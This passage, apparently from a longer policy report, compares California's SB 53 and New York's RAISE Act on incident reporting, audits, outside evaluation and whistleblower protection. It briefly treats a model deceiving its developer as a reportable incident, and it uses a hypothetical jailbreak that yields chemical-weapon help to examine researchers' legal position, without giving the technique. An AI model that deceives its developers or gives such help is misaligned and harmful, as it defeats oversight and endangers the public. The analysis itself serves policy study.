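Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, and so are copies that DIGIT sends to other government bodies. Legislators also meant to exempt the summaries of internal-use risks, but the RAISE Act's exemption refers to section 1421, and the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat the summaries as exempt despite this error.

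New York allows wider sharing within government. DIGIT may share incident reports and internal-risk summaries with "other governmental entities", and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. California's rules on sharing don't mention the summaries. Before sharing a report, Cal OES must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while DIGIT may choose whether to consider such risks.

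This wording seems to let DIGIT send reports to Cal OES, but Cal OES has no equally direct way to send reports to DIGIT. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York can exempt a report from its own public records law but not from another state's, so a state that received reports this way would need suitable protections of its own.

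Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't specifically let the state pass findings to competing developers.

DIGIT must produce an annual report from 1 January 2028, a year after California's first is due. The report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, along with any changes to the law it recommends. The sponsors said DIGIT would publish the report, but the statute only requires DIGIT to send it to the governor and legislative leaders.

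### Registration, fees and new rules

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such requirement.

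Registration should help modestly with incident reporting, because DIGIT will know which large companies are covered and whom to contact if it hears nothing from them. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents but don't have to register, so the office may not know they exist.

Registered companies will share DIGIT's operating costs, but the law doesn't specify how DFS should calculate each company's share. The Working Group had worried that a state might lack the staff to understand the reports it received. These payments give New York a way to pay for that staff without DIGIT having to compete for money in the state budget each year.

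A company that fails to register owes any unpaid fees and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which DIGIT can impose itself after a hearing. The penalty comes to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity and the ban on operating without a statement are probably stronger incentives.

DIGIT can also adopt rules to carry out the law, and it may consider requiring more reports or publications if they would help safety and transparency. The statute mentions information about what happens after a critical safety incident, so DIGIT could require a follow-up report on the cause and the repair, which neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California gave no comparable rule-making power to the agency that oversees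 SB 53.

DIGIT also has more say over internal-risk summaries than Cal OES does. In New York, large developers must send the summaries every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule, whereas in California a developer can choose the schedule and inform Cal OES. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking DIGIT for a less frequent schedule.

### Higher fines with the same gap

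Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that hid five incidents could owe up to $13 million in New York and $5 million in California if a court treated each incident as a separate violation. Under the June bill, the New York maximum for the same five incidents would have been $130 million.

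As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. The amended section omits the June bill's provision for court orders, but the Attorney General keeps any powers that other laws provide.

### New York's preparations in late 2026

The statute refers to DIGIT only as "an office" within DFS. Hochul announced the office's name and its broader role of overseeing the state's laws on AI and digital technology, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

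The office was slow to hire staff. Hochul introduced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November so that large developers could register by 1 January. The portal requires a login. Bot Mutiny found that the state's announcement did not name any company that had registered.

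A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in James's office and develop policy proposals. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, would lead it and that hiring was under way.

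New York will therefore have one team that receives reports and another that can sue over missing ones. California similarly divides the work between Cal OES and its own Attorney General.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act side by side

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Who receives reports** | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS |
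| **Who must report** | All frontier developers | All frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt |
| **What they must report** | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
| **Ordinary deadline** | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
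| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| **Reports from the public** | Allowed; Cal OES may review them | Allowed; DIGIT may review them |
| **Public records requests** | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt |
| **Sharing incident reports** | With the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | With any other government body |
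| **Internal-risk summaries** | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule DIGIT accepts |
| **First annual report** | Due 1 January 2027 | Required from 1 January 2028 |
| **Registration and fees** | None | Large developers must register and pay the office's costs |
| **Power to add reporting rules** | No broad power | Broad power for DIGIT |
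| **Maximum fine for a large developer** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's geographical limit applies to the model rather than to where an injury occurs. If people in New York can use a model, an injury it causes in Ohio can still be reportable to DIGIT.

### Is 72 hours better than 15 days?

The 72-hour deadline is older than SB 53's 15-day one. California's vetoed SB 1047 used it in 2024, and the federal FRONTIER Act would use it too, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In their announcement, Gounardes and Bores listed the faster deadline as one way their law went beyond California's, but they didn't explain what the state would do with the extra 12 days.

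New York's shorter ordinary deadline could allow earlier warnings. If thieves have used a stolen model to attack one hospital, others may be next, and a warning on the third day is more useful than one on the fifteenth. The shorter deadline helps most when the danger is serious but not immediate, because both states already have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, which should cover the most urgent cases.

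A model that deceives its developer is the best example. The deception may not have put anyone in danger yet, so the 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply, but if the company planned to keep using the model or release it, regulators would want to know about the deception quickly. This kind of incident is also the hardest to assess in three days, because engineers have to judge whether the deception was real and how much it raises the risk of catastrophe.

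A company in that position may report too much, sending DIGIT every suspicious log file to be safe, or too little, deciding that its evidence doesn't yet support a reasonable belief. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to ensure that their internal processes can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time. That takes preparation, and the engineers who understand the problem best will also be trying to fix it.

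However, the report is short, and the developer can correct mistakes later. Neither law requires a finished investigation, although opponents of SB 53 complained that even 15 days might be too little time to establish the facts.

A short report written within 72 hours may contain little that DIGIT can use, and the developer has no duty to add to it. California's 15-day deadline would often produce a fuller account. The best solution would be to require a brief notice within 72 hours and a follow-up some weeks later. DIGIT appears to have the power to ask for the follow-up.

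Businesses also object to different rules in different states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the law as "another unique state standard" and lists the 72-hour deadline as a leading difference from California's. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the December deal because it largely aligned the two laws, and its statement did not object to the deadline. The mismatch alone should add little work because the two reports contain the same four items, so a developer can write one for New York and send a copy to California early.

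On balance, the shorter deadline seems better, because reporting early is a small burden on the company and could occasionally matter a great deal. How much it helps will depend on how quickly DIGIT reads the reports, and the law sets no deadline for that.

The deadline also matters less than the definition of an incident. In the earlier example of stolen weights, SB 53 gave Redfern until 19 May to report. New York's final rules, had they been in force, would have moved the deadline to 7 May. The June 2025 bill would probably have required a report by 12 March, three days after Redfern discovered the theft and more than a month before the thieves attacked the hospital.

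### Did the Working Group influence New York directly?

There is little evidence that the Working Group's draft report shaped the RAISE Act's reporting rules. Bores introduced the Assembly bill on 5 March 2025, almost two weeks before the draft was released. Legislators amended the bill before passing it in June, so the draft could have affected the later wording, but SB 1047 is a much more likely source for the reporting rules. Both bills set a 72-hour deadline, covered only incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, and listed almost the same four kinds of event.

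The sponsors didn't credit the group when the bill passed. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international panel of experts, as evidence of the danger.

The only direct trace appeared seven weeks later. In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, a joint statement with Bores, Gounardes (2025) quoted a warning from "one recent report" that the opportunity to govern AI "may not remain open indefinitely", and linked to the California report. The sponsors used the same quotation when Hochul signed the bill in December. This shows that they knew the report and used it to argue that the matter was urgent. But the quotation isn't about incident reporting, and the legislature had already passed the bill by July.

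The group's influence on New York's law through SB 53 is easier to see. Its best-documented contribution to California's law was combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the public. New York's June bill had no channel for public reports. The amendment added one, in a reporting section that largely follows California's.

New York's bill also influenced SB 53, whose 24-hour rule came from a comparison with that bill. New York's legislators then copied the rule into their own law.

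## Do the laws require outside evaluation of AI models?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires outside evaluation. Both require large frontier developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but a developer can probably comply without using any. Legislators in both states proposed annual audits in 2025 and dropped them before passing the bills. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require such audits, starting in 2028.

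A law on outside scrutiny could impose any of three duties:

- **Access:** a developer must let outsiders test its model.
- **Audit:** a developer must have someone independent check whether it follows its own safety framework or the law.
- **Disclosure:** a developer must tell the public whether outsiders tested its model.

An audit cannot replace testing, because an auditor could confirm that Redfern, the imaginary developer from earlier, ran every test it had promised and still not know whether the tests were any good. An outside tester could find a dangerous flaw in Redfern's model even if the company had followed every rule.

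The Working Group mainly wanted outsiders to be able to test models, but neither law requires developers to let them. CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, might be the part of SB 53 that helps outside testers most directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the cluster was meant to support AI research and safety testing. But legislators have to fund it first, and it wouldn't give testers access to companies' private models.

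### What developers must disclose

Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and whether its safeguards work. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

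New York has the same two requirements, but the amendment printed by the New York State Assembly requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A one-sentence answer would be harder to defend in New York. California's July 2025 draft also required "specific detail", until trade groups objected that so much detail would help attackers and tie companies to outdated methods.

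Neither law defines "third party." The Working Group distinguished independent outsiders from contractors a developer pays, but the July draft of SB 53 used "third party" for contractors too. If courts read the final law the same way, a developer could count a consultancy it hired as a third-party evaluator.

That would matter less if the developer had to describe the relationship. The July draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it out, would have required a developer that used a third party to publish:

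- when the third party had access to the model before release, and how much;
- whether the third party was independent;
- any limits the developer placed on the assessment;
- any limits on what the third party could tell the public or government officials.

The final law replaced all of this with a requirement to report "the extent to which" evaluators were involved. If Redfern gave a consultancy two days with a model and forbade it to publish anything, readers would have learned both facts under the July draft. Under the final law, Redfern could probably say only that an outside firm took part in a limited assessment. This is a serious loss because readers can't tell how much weight to give an evaluation without knowing what the evaluator was allowed to do.

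Legislators also dropped the July draft's requirement that developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. New York's June 2025 bill had a related rule that developers keep enough information about their tests for third parties to repeat them, but the final RAISE Act does not include it.

Both laws define deployment in a way that makes outside testing slightly easier. Giving someone a model mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can send an unreleased model to testers without first publishing a transparency report.

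### If a developer uses no outside evaluator

A large developer that does all its own testing still has to publish a framework and a transparency report. The report would have to make clear that no third-party evaluators were involved, and summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Like every frontier developer, the company must also publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact it.

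A company's framework must describe how it approaches "using third parties." According to the committee's September analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework stating that the company relies on its own staff would therefore probably comply in California. In New York, the company might have to explain that choice in more detail.

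The disclosure duty has other gaps:

- **Smaller developers.** Only large frontier developers have to say anything about outside evaluators.
- **Internal models.** Transparency reports cover only released models, so a developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company doesn't have to tell the public whether outsiders tested it.
- **Redactions.** A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

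Disclosure may still encourage some outside testing, because customers and journalists can compare companies and a developer may not want to be the only one reporting none. The Working Group hoped for this kind of pressure. It works best when people can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, but the final wording makes that difficult.

### When a promise to use outsiders becomes binding

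Both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If Redfern promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, it breaks the law by releasing a model without that test. It could face the same maximum fine as for hiding an incident. Falsely claiming that an outside test took place could also violate the ban on materially false statements.

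However, Redfern chooses what to promise. It can also remove the promise later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company that makes no promise about outside testing can't be fined for breaking one, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep frameworks vague.

The LessWrong post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* calls this treatment of outside assessment the act's central structural weakness. It points out that the RAISE Act doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a model or require anyone to send the findings to regulators. A developer can satisfy it equally well with rigorous evaluators or with consultants who only complete a checklist. The post is right about what the law requires, and its criticism applies equally to SB 53. Companies that want credit for rigorous testing can publish more than the minimum,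 but neither law requires less careful companies to do so.

### California's dropped audit duty

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but SB 53 had no audit requirement when Wiener expanded it on 8 July 2025. The Assembly's privacy committee said the bill was missing this part of the Working Group's advice, and Wiener agreed at the 16 July hearing to add an audit requirement.

The July bill would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol (the bill's term for a framework) and listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance. The audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models, and the developer would have had to give it any material it reasonably needed.

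Within 30 days of finishing the audit, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General only a "high-level summary", which would have been exempt from public records requests. The developer would have kept the full report for five years. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10,000.

The committee presented audits as carrying out the Working Group's recommendation on third-party assessment, but they were a different kind of check. The arguments it quoted, about thousands of willing testers with diverse backgrounds, support letting many people test models but give little support to hiring one firm to read a company's records. The better argument for audits is that a framework is legally binding only in theory if nobody outside the company can see whether the company is following it.

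The committee also wrote, mistakenly, that the RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. AGORA's copy of the bill that passed in June contains no audit requirement, and the committee's footnote links to an earlier version. California legislators therefore added audits partly to match a requirement that New York had already dropped.

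The duty lasted less than two months. Legislators removed it in the version of 2 September, three days before they rewrote the incident definitions. The September amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so auditors and outside testers hired by a developer aren't covered.

### New York's dropped audit duty

Audits were one of the RAISE Act's original aims. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Assemblymember Bores listed four things AI companies should do, including having a third party review their safety plans.

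The bill he introduced in March 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter than California's July draft. Audits would have begun when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever came later. The auditor would have checked compliance with all the bill's safety and transparency rules, not only with the company's own plan. Those rules included a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the auditor might have had to judge the risk from the model itself.

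The public would also have seen more, because the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer would have had to send that version to the Attorney General and provide the full report on request.

Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025, not during Governor Hochul's negotiations in December. They probably removed it in the second round of amendments, since Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* still lists independent audits in its summary of the first amended version. MultiState reports the removal but gives no reason for it.

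Senator Gounardes tried to restore the duty in May 2026 with a separate bill that would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year (New York State Senate, 2026). The table compares the bill with the two dropped proposals.

| | California draft, July 2025 | New York bill, March 2025 | New York bill, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audits start** | 1 January 2030 | When the law takes effect, or 90 days after a company qualifies, if later | 31 January 2027 at the earliest |
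| **What the auditor checks** | Whether the developer follows its safety protocol, and whether the protocol is clear | Compliance with the bill's safety and transparency rules, and internal controls | Whether the developer follows its framework, whether the framework is clear, and whether redactions and statements about risk hold up |
| **Who hires the auditor** | The developer | The developer | The developer, but only from a state-accredited list from 2029 |
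| **What the state gets** | A high-level summary | The redacted report, and the full one on request | The full report on request |
| **What the public gets** | Anonymised information in an annual state report | The redacted report | A summary written by the verifier |

The 2026 bill would also have the verifier compare its findings with the company's public statements about catastrophic risk. This would help the Attorney General enforce the ban on false statements, which is hard to do from published documents alone.

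### The arguments over audits

California's committee listed the audit duty among the parts of the bill that legislators had cut to satisfy opponents, but it didn't identify who had objected to audits. The main trade-group letters it reprinted don't show this either. CalChamber wrote its July letter about a version with no audit duty, and its September letter about a version from which legislators had already removed the duty.

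The committee did discuss general objections to AI audits. The most practical was that there might not be enough qualified auditors. It replied that a government can help a useful market grow, and that a 2030 start date gave auditors four years to prepare. This is a reasonable answer, because firms are more likely to train auditors if they know that customers will need them. But it leaves the public without audits for four years, during which models may improve a great deal. Gounardes's bill instead lets developers choose any verifier without financial ties to them until 2029 and requires accreditation after that.

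The lack of agreed standards, which commenters on the Working Group's draft report had also raised, is a stronger objection to mandatory model testing than to audits, because nobody yet agrees on exactly how to measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. To check whether Redfern ran a promised test before release, an auditor mostly needs access to the company's records. A vague framework would make even that check difficult, but the July draft dealt with this by having the auditor report the unclear passages.

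The commenters were also concerned that evaluators struggled to get access to models, which is a reason to write access into the law. The July draft included access for auditors, but only to materials they reasonably needed to assess compliance.

Opponents raised cost mostly as an objection to the bill as a whole. CalChamber and its allies warned of "substantial compliance costs", and Chamber of Progress worried about the burden on start-ups. The July draft's $100 million revenue threshold would have exempted most start-ups from audits. The committee quoted the Working Group's suggestion that outside verification might reduce a company's legal risk by helping it show that it followed good practice. It is uncertain whether this would offset the auditor's fee, but a company with more than $100 million in revenue should be able to afford a yearly check of its safety records.

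The committee argued for audits by comparing companies that assess their own work to students grading their own exams. It also argued that earlier independent audits of energy companies could have changed the course of the climate crisis. The exam comparison is fair, but it overlooks that the companies would also have written the safety plans they were audited against. A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass every audit by following it.

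Letting a company choose and pay its auditor also creates a conflict of interest, since an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. The July draft required the auditor to be independent but gave little detail on how to ensure this. Gounardes's bill has more specific rules. It would forbid payment that depends on the result, bar verifiers and developers from having a financial stake in each other, and let DIGIT stop a verifier's staff from moving straight to a job with a developer. The company would still choose which accredited firm to hire.

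The objections were better reasons to delay audits and tighten the rules on independence than to drop audits altogether. California could have kept its 2030 start date or required audits of the largest companies first. The requirement would have been modest, but it would have given the Attorney General regular evidence about whether companies were keeping their promises. Without audits, the state depends mainly on employees, journalists and the companies' own publications.

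### What California added in 2026

In 2026, California passed two more laws, both on the supply of evaluators and auditors. The governor described them in the November announcement of further AI proposals.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. This framework is closer to what the Working Group wanted than the dropped audit requirement was, because these organisations can examine the model as well as the company's compliance. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Her bill was already pending when her committee added audits to SB 53.

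Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator. The governor's announcement says SB 813's organisations "can" assess models, and it lists mandatory third-party oversight as a new proposal, which suggests the state doesn't already require it. The announcement doesn't specify who would choose or pay an evaluator under either law, or mention any duty to send findings to the state.

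The two laws could still weaken the objections raised in 2025. A registry with standards makes it easier to find a qualified auditor and harder for a company to pass off a friendly consultant as an independent one. But SB 53 requires no audit, so the registry will affect frontier safety only if developers hire auditors voluntarily or another law requires them to. Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster than planned.

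### Illinois makes audits mandatory

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years before California's would have.

The largest AI developers operate across the country, so many of the companies that Illinois covers will probably have to follow SB 53 and the RAISE Act too. An Illinois audit could uncover a broken promise that also violates California or New York law. Neither law specifically requires a developer to pass on the findings, although DIGIT could probably ask for them under its power to require more reports.

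Illinois will also test the claim that auditors are too scarce. If enough qualified firms are available in 2028, California and New York will have less reason to wait. If there are too few, companies may get quick audits that satisfy the law but reveal little about safety.

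## Can someone who finds a flaw report it safely?

Some employees of AI developers can report a flaw safely, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' goodwill. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger, but it doesn't protect independent researchers, contracted evaluators or ordinary users. The RAISE Act protects nobody who reports a problem. Both laws let members of the public send reports to the state, but neither stops a company from banning or suing the sender.

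### A jailbreak that works on three companies' models

Suppose that in March 2027, when both laws apply, an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that gets Redfern's model to give expert help with a chemical weapon. Redfern is the imaginary developer from earlier. She tries the jailbreak on two competitors' models, and it works on those too. All three companies are large frontier developers. As far as she knows, nobody else has found the jailbreak and nobody has been harmed.

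Her position would be different if she had found it as an evaluator, an employee or an ordinary user.

| Who finds it | What the company might do | Protection in California | Protection in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Close her accounts or sue | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Contracted evaluator | Enforce a confidentiality clause or end the contract | None in SB 53 | The general whistleblower law may protect an individual contractor |
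| Employee | Fire or demote her | SB 53, if her job concerns these risks; otherwise a general law on reporting violations | The general whistleblower law |
| Ordinary user | Close his account | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |

The jailbreak is not a critical safety incident in either state. Nobody has stolen a model's weights, no catastrophe has happened, and no model has escaped control and injured someone. The laws' deception provisions cover a model that tricks its developer, so they don't apply to a person tricking a model. Redfern therefore has no duty to report the jailbreak to the state, even after the researcher tells the company about it.

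The researcher can write to the state, but nobody there has to read her report. She would also have to explain why the jailbreak qualifies as a critical safety incident, but it doesn't qualify. Sending the report could also be risky, because the public records exemption in Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 might not cover it, and someone could then request a copy of a working jailbreak.

Neither law requires anyone to warn the other two companies. The states may share incident reports only within government, and Redfern may keep what it learns to itself. The researcher has to contact each company separately. SB 53 makes this slightly easier by requiring every frontier developer to give people a way to contact it in its transparency report. But the developer doesn't have to reply or fix the flaw.

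By reporting the jailbreak to all three companies it affects, she gives each one evidence that she broke its rules. Each could close her account, and could sue her if its terms forbid such tests. SB 53 bans retaliation only against employees, so her safety depends on each company's own policy, and a promise from Redfern wouldn't bind the other two.

She has a somewhat better route in California if she thinks a company has broken the law. The Attorney General runs a hotline, created by an older statute, for reporting possible violations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. A jailbreak alone breaks no law, but if Redfern kept claiming that its safeguards stopped all such requests after she had shown otherwise, she could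 report a possible false statement about catastrophic risk, though using the hotline wouldn't protect her accounts.

An ordinary user who copies the jailbreak from an online forum is in the same legal position as the researcher, but a company's research policy may not help someone who wasn't doing research. The states' public reporting channels are more useful to users after an injury, because the injury may make the event a critical safety incident.

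### Were a safe harbor and routing ever in the bills?

The Working Group recommended a safe harbor for researchers and a way to route flaw reports to every affected company. Legislators seem never to have included either idea in any draft of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The March 2025 text of SB 53 contains only whistleblower rules and plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The 8 July version came after the Working Group's final report, but the detailed summary of that version by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes neither a safe harbor nor routing. The amendments the committee proposed that month don't include them either. Its September list of concessions to opponents includes audits and protection for contractors, but not a safe harbor or routing.

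New York's record is similar. Neither idea appears in the bill that Bores introduced in the State Assembly in March 2025, the bill that both houses passed in June, or the final law.

California legislators removed audits after opponents attacked the bill, so a new audit proposal would likely meet resistance. The absence of a safe harbor is weaker evidence of opposition, because nobody tested how much resistance one would meet.

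One clause in New York's March bill would have voided contract terms that, in exchange for access to a developer's products, waived liability for breaking the act or made it harder to enforce. A company could not have used its terms of service to escape liability for a violation, but it could still have banned a tester. The June bill doesn't contain the clause.

California could have written a partial safe harbor modeled on SB 53's employee rules. Those rules bar a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents certain employees from going to the Attorney General. A similar clause could stop developers from enforcing their terms of service against people who test models in good faith and report what they find. Companies could still sue under federal law, but the clause could prevent account bans, the harm that researchers have documented.

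### An evaluator working under contract

Now suppose Redfern hires a consultancy to test its model, and an employee of the consultancy finds the jailbreak. Redfern invited the test, so she doesn't have to worry about being banned for running it. But she has a problem if Redfern doesn't fix the flaw and the contract forbids the consultancy from telling anyone else.

SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover contractors, including those hired as red-teamers to attack a model and find its weaknesses. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that contract evaluators have no protection from retaliation even if they take part in a government investigation. LawAI considers the gap important because frontier companies often use contractors for this work. Someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she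 is really an employee, but a consultancy's staff on a short project would find that much harder.

Under the 8 July version, Redfern could not have used a contract to stop an outside assessor, or the assessor's staff, from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill's transparency rules. So the consultancy could have reported the jailbreak despite the confidentiality clause, if the danger was great enough.

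Even that version protected outside firms only from contracts and policies that prevented disclosure. It didn't ban retaliation against them, so Redfern could have retaliated by hiring a different consultancy next time. It also didn't cover a warning to the two competitors.

The evaluator has some protection against her own employer, the consultancy. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers from punishing employees for telling a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. So the consultancy probably couldn't fire her for reporting that Redfern had lied about its safeguards. But Redfern could stop using the consultancy, which gives the consultancy a reason to discourage such reports.

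### What SB 53 gives employees

An employee of Redfern has more protection, but how much depends on her job. The main rules, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025), protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

A safety engineer should qualify, but a salesperson should not. A network security engineer is a harder case, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that courts may have to decide.

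A covered employee may report either of two things:

- that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

A report of danger must involve a risk that meets the same casualty or damage threshold as in SB 53's reporting rules. But the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) covers any foundation model, not only frontier models. Nobody needs to have been hurt, and the company needn't have broken any law.

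The employee also doesn't need proof of the danger, only "reasonable cause to believe" in it. Redfern's safety engineer probably has reasonable cause if the jailbreak reliably produces expert instructions for an attack that could kill hundreds of people and the company plans to leave the model available. She probably doesn't if the instructions add nothing to what textbooks contain, or if the worst plausible attack would injure a dozen people. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short.

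Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a flaw to the Attorney General, including through the hotline, or to a federal authority. It also protects her if she tells a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She has the strongest legal protection of anyone who might find a flaw, but the section doesn't protect her if she tells a journalist, the public or competitors whose models have the same flaw and who also need to fix it.

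Cal OES receives the companies' incident reports, but it isn't on the list of recipients for reports of danger. An employee who thinks the company has broken the law can still report it to Cal OES under the general whistleblower law, which covers reports to any government agency. LawAI also doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation, so a well-founded warning might lead to no action.

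Large frontier developers must also provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously on the same two subjects. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Redfern's engineer might reasonably use this process first, because the company, unlike the Attorney General, can repair the model.

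An employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An engineer with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and fired her. LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to identify people who report, especially if few employees can use the process, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying.

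LawAI also argues that the state's channels have no confidentiality requirement. This seems too strong for the hotline, which protects the caller's identity at least during the initial review.

### If the company retaliates

Suppose Redfern fires the engineer three weeks after she calls the hotline. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Redfern must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

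A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether Redfern's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. Redfern can't suspend that order by appealing. If the engineer wins, the court may make Redfern pay her lawyers' fees.

It is less clear what else she would receive. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that SB 53 doesn't mention back pay or damages, and that it allows agreements that send such disputes to private arbitration. LawAI expects that an employee who sued for retaliation could get damages. That is probably right, because section 1107.1 adds to the remedies in other state laws rather than replacing them. But vague remedies can make a case longer and more expensive for someone who has just lost her job.

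SB 53's fine for retaliation is much smaller than its other penalties. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for hiding an incident. A lawsuit and the publicity around it are a more serious threat to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Employees who aren't covered, such as Redfern's salesperson, have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects every employee but only for reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves those rights and makes them more useful by giving developers more legal duties. If Redfern promised in its safety framework to fix this kind of jailbreak before releasing a model, then released the model without the fix, the salesperson could report the broken promise. She could also report a hidden incident or a false statement about catastrophic risk.

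### How both states narrowed their whistleblower rules

The early version of SB 53 protected more people than the final law does. An April 2025 analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee called whistleblowers potentially the "last line of defense" when companies put growth or profit ahead of the public. The committee had received no timely opposition. New York's first bill protected almost the same group as the early version of SB 53.

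| | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE bill, March 2025 | RAISE Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Nobody |
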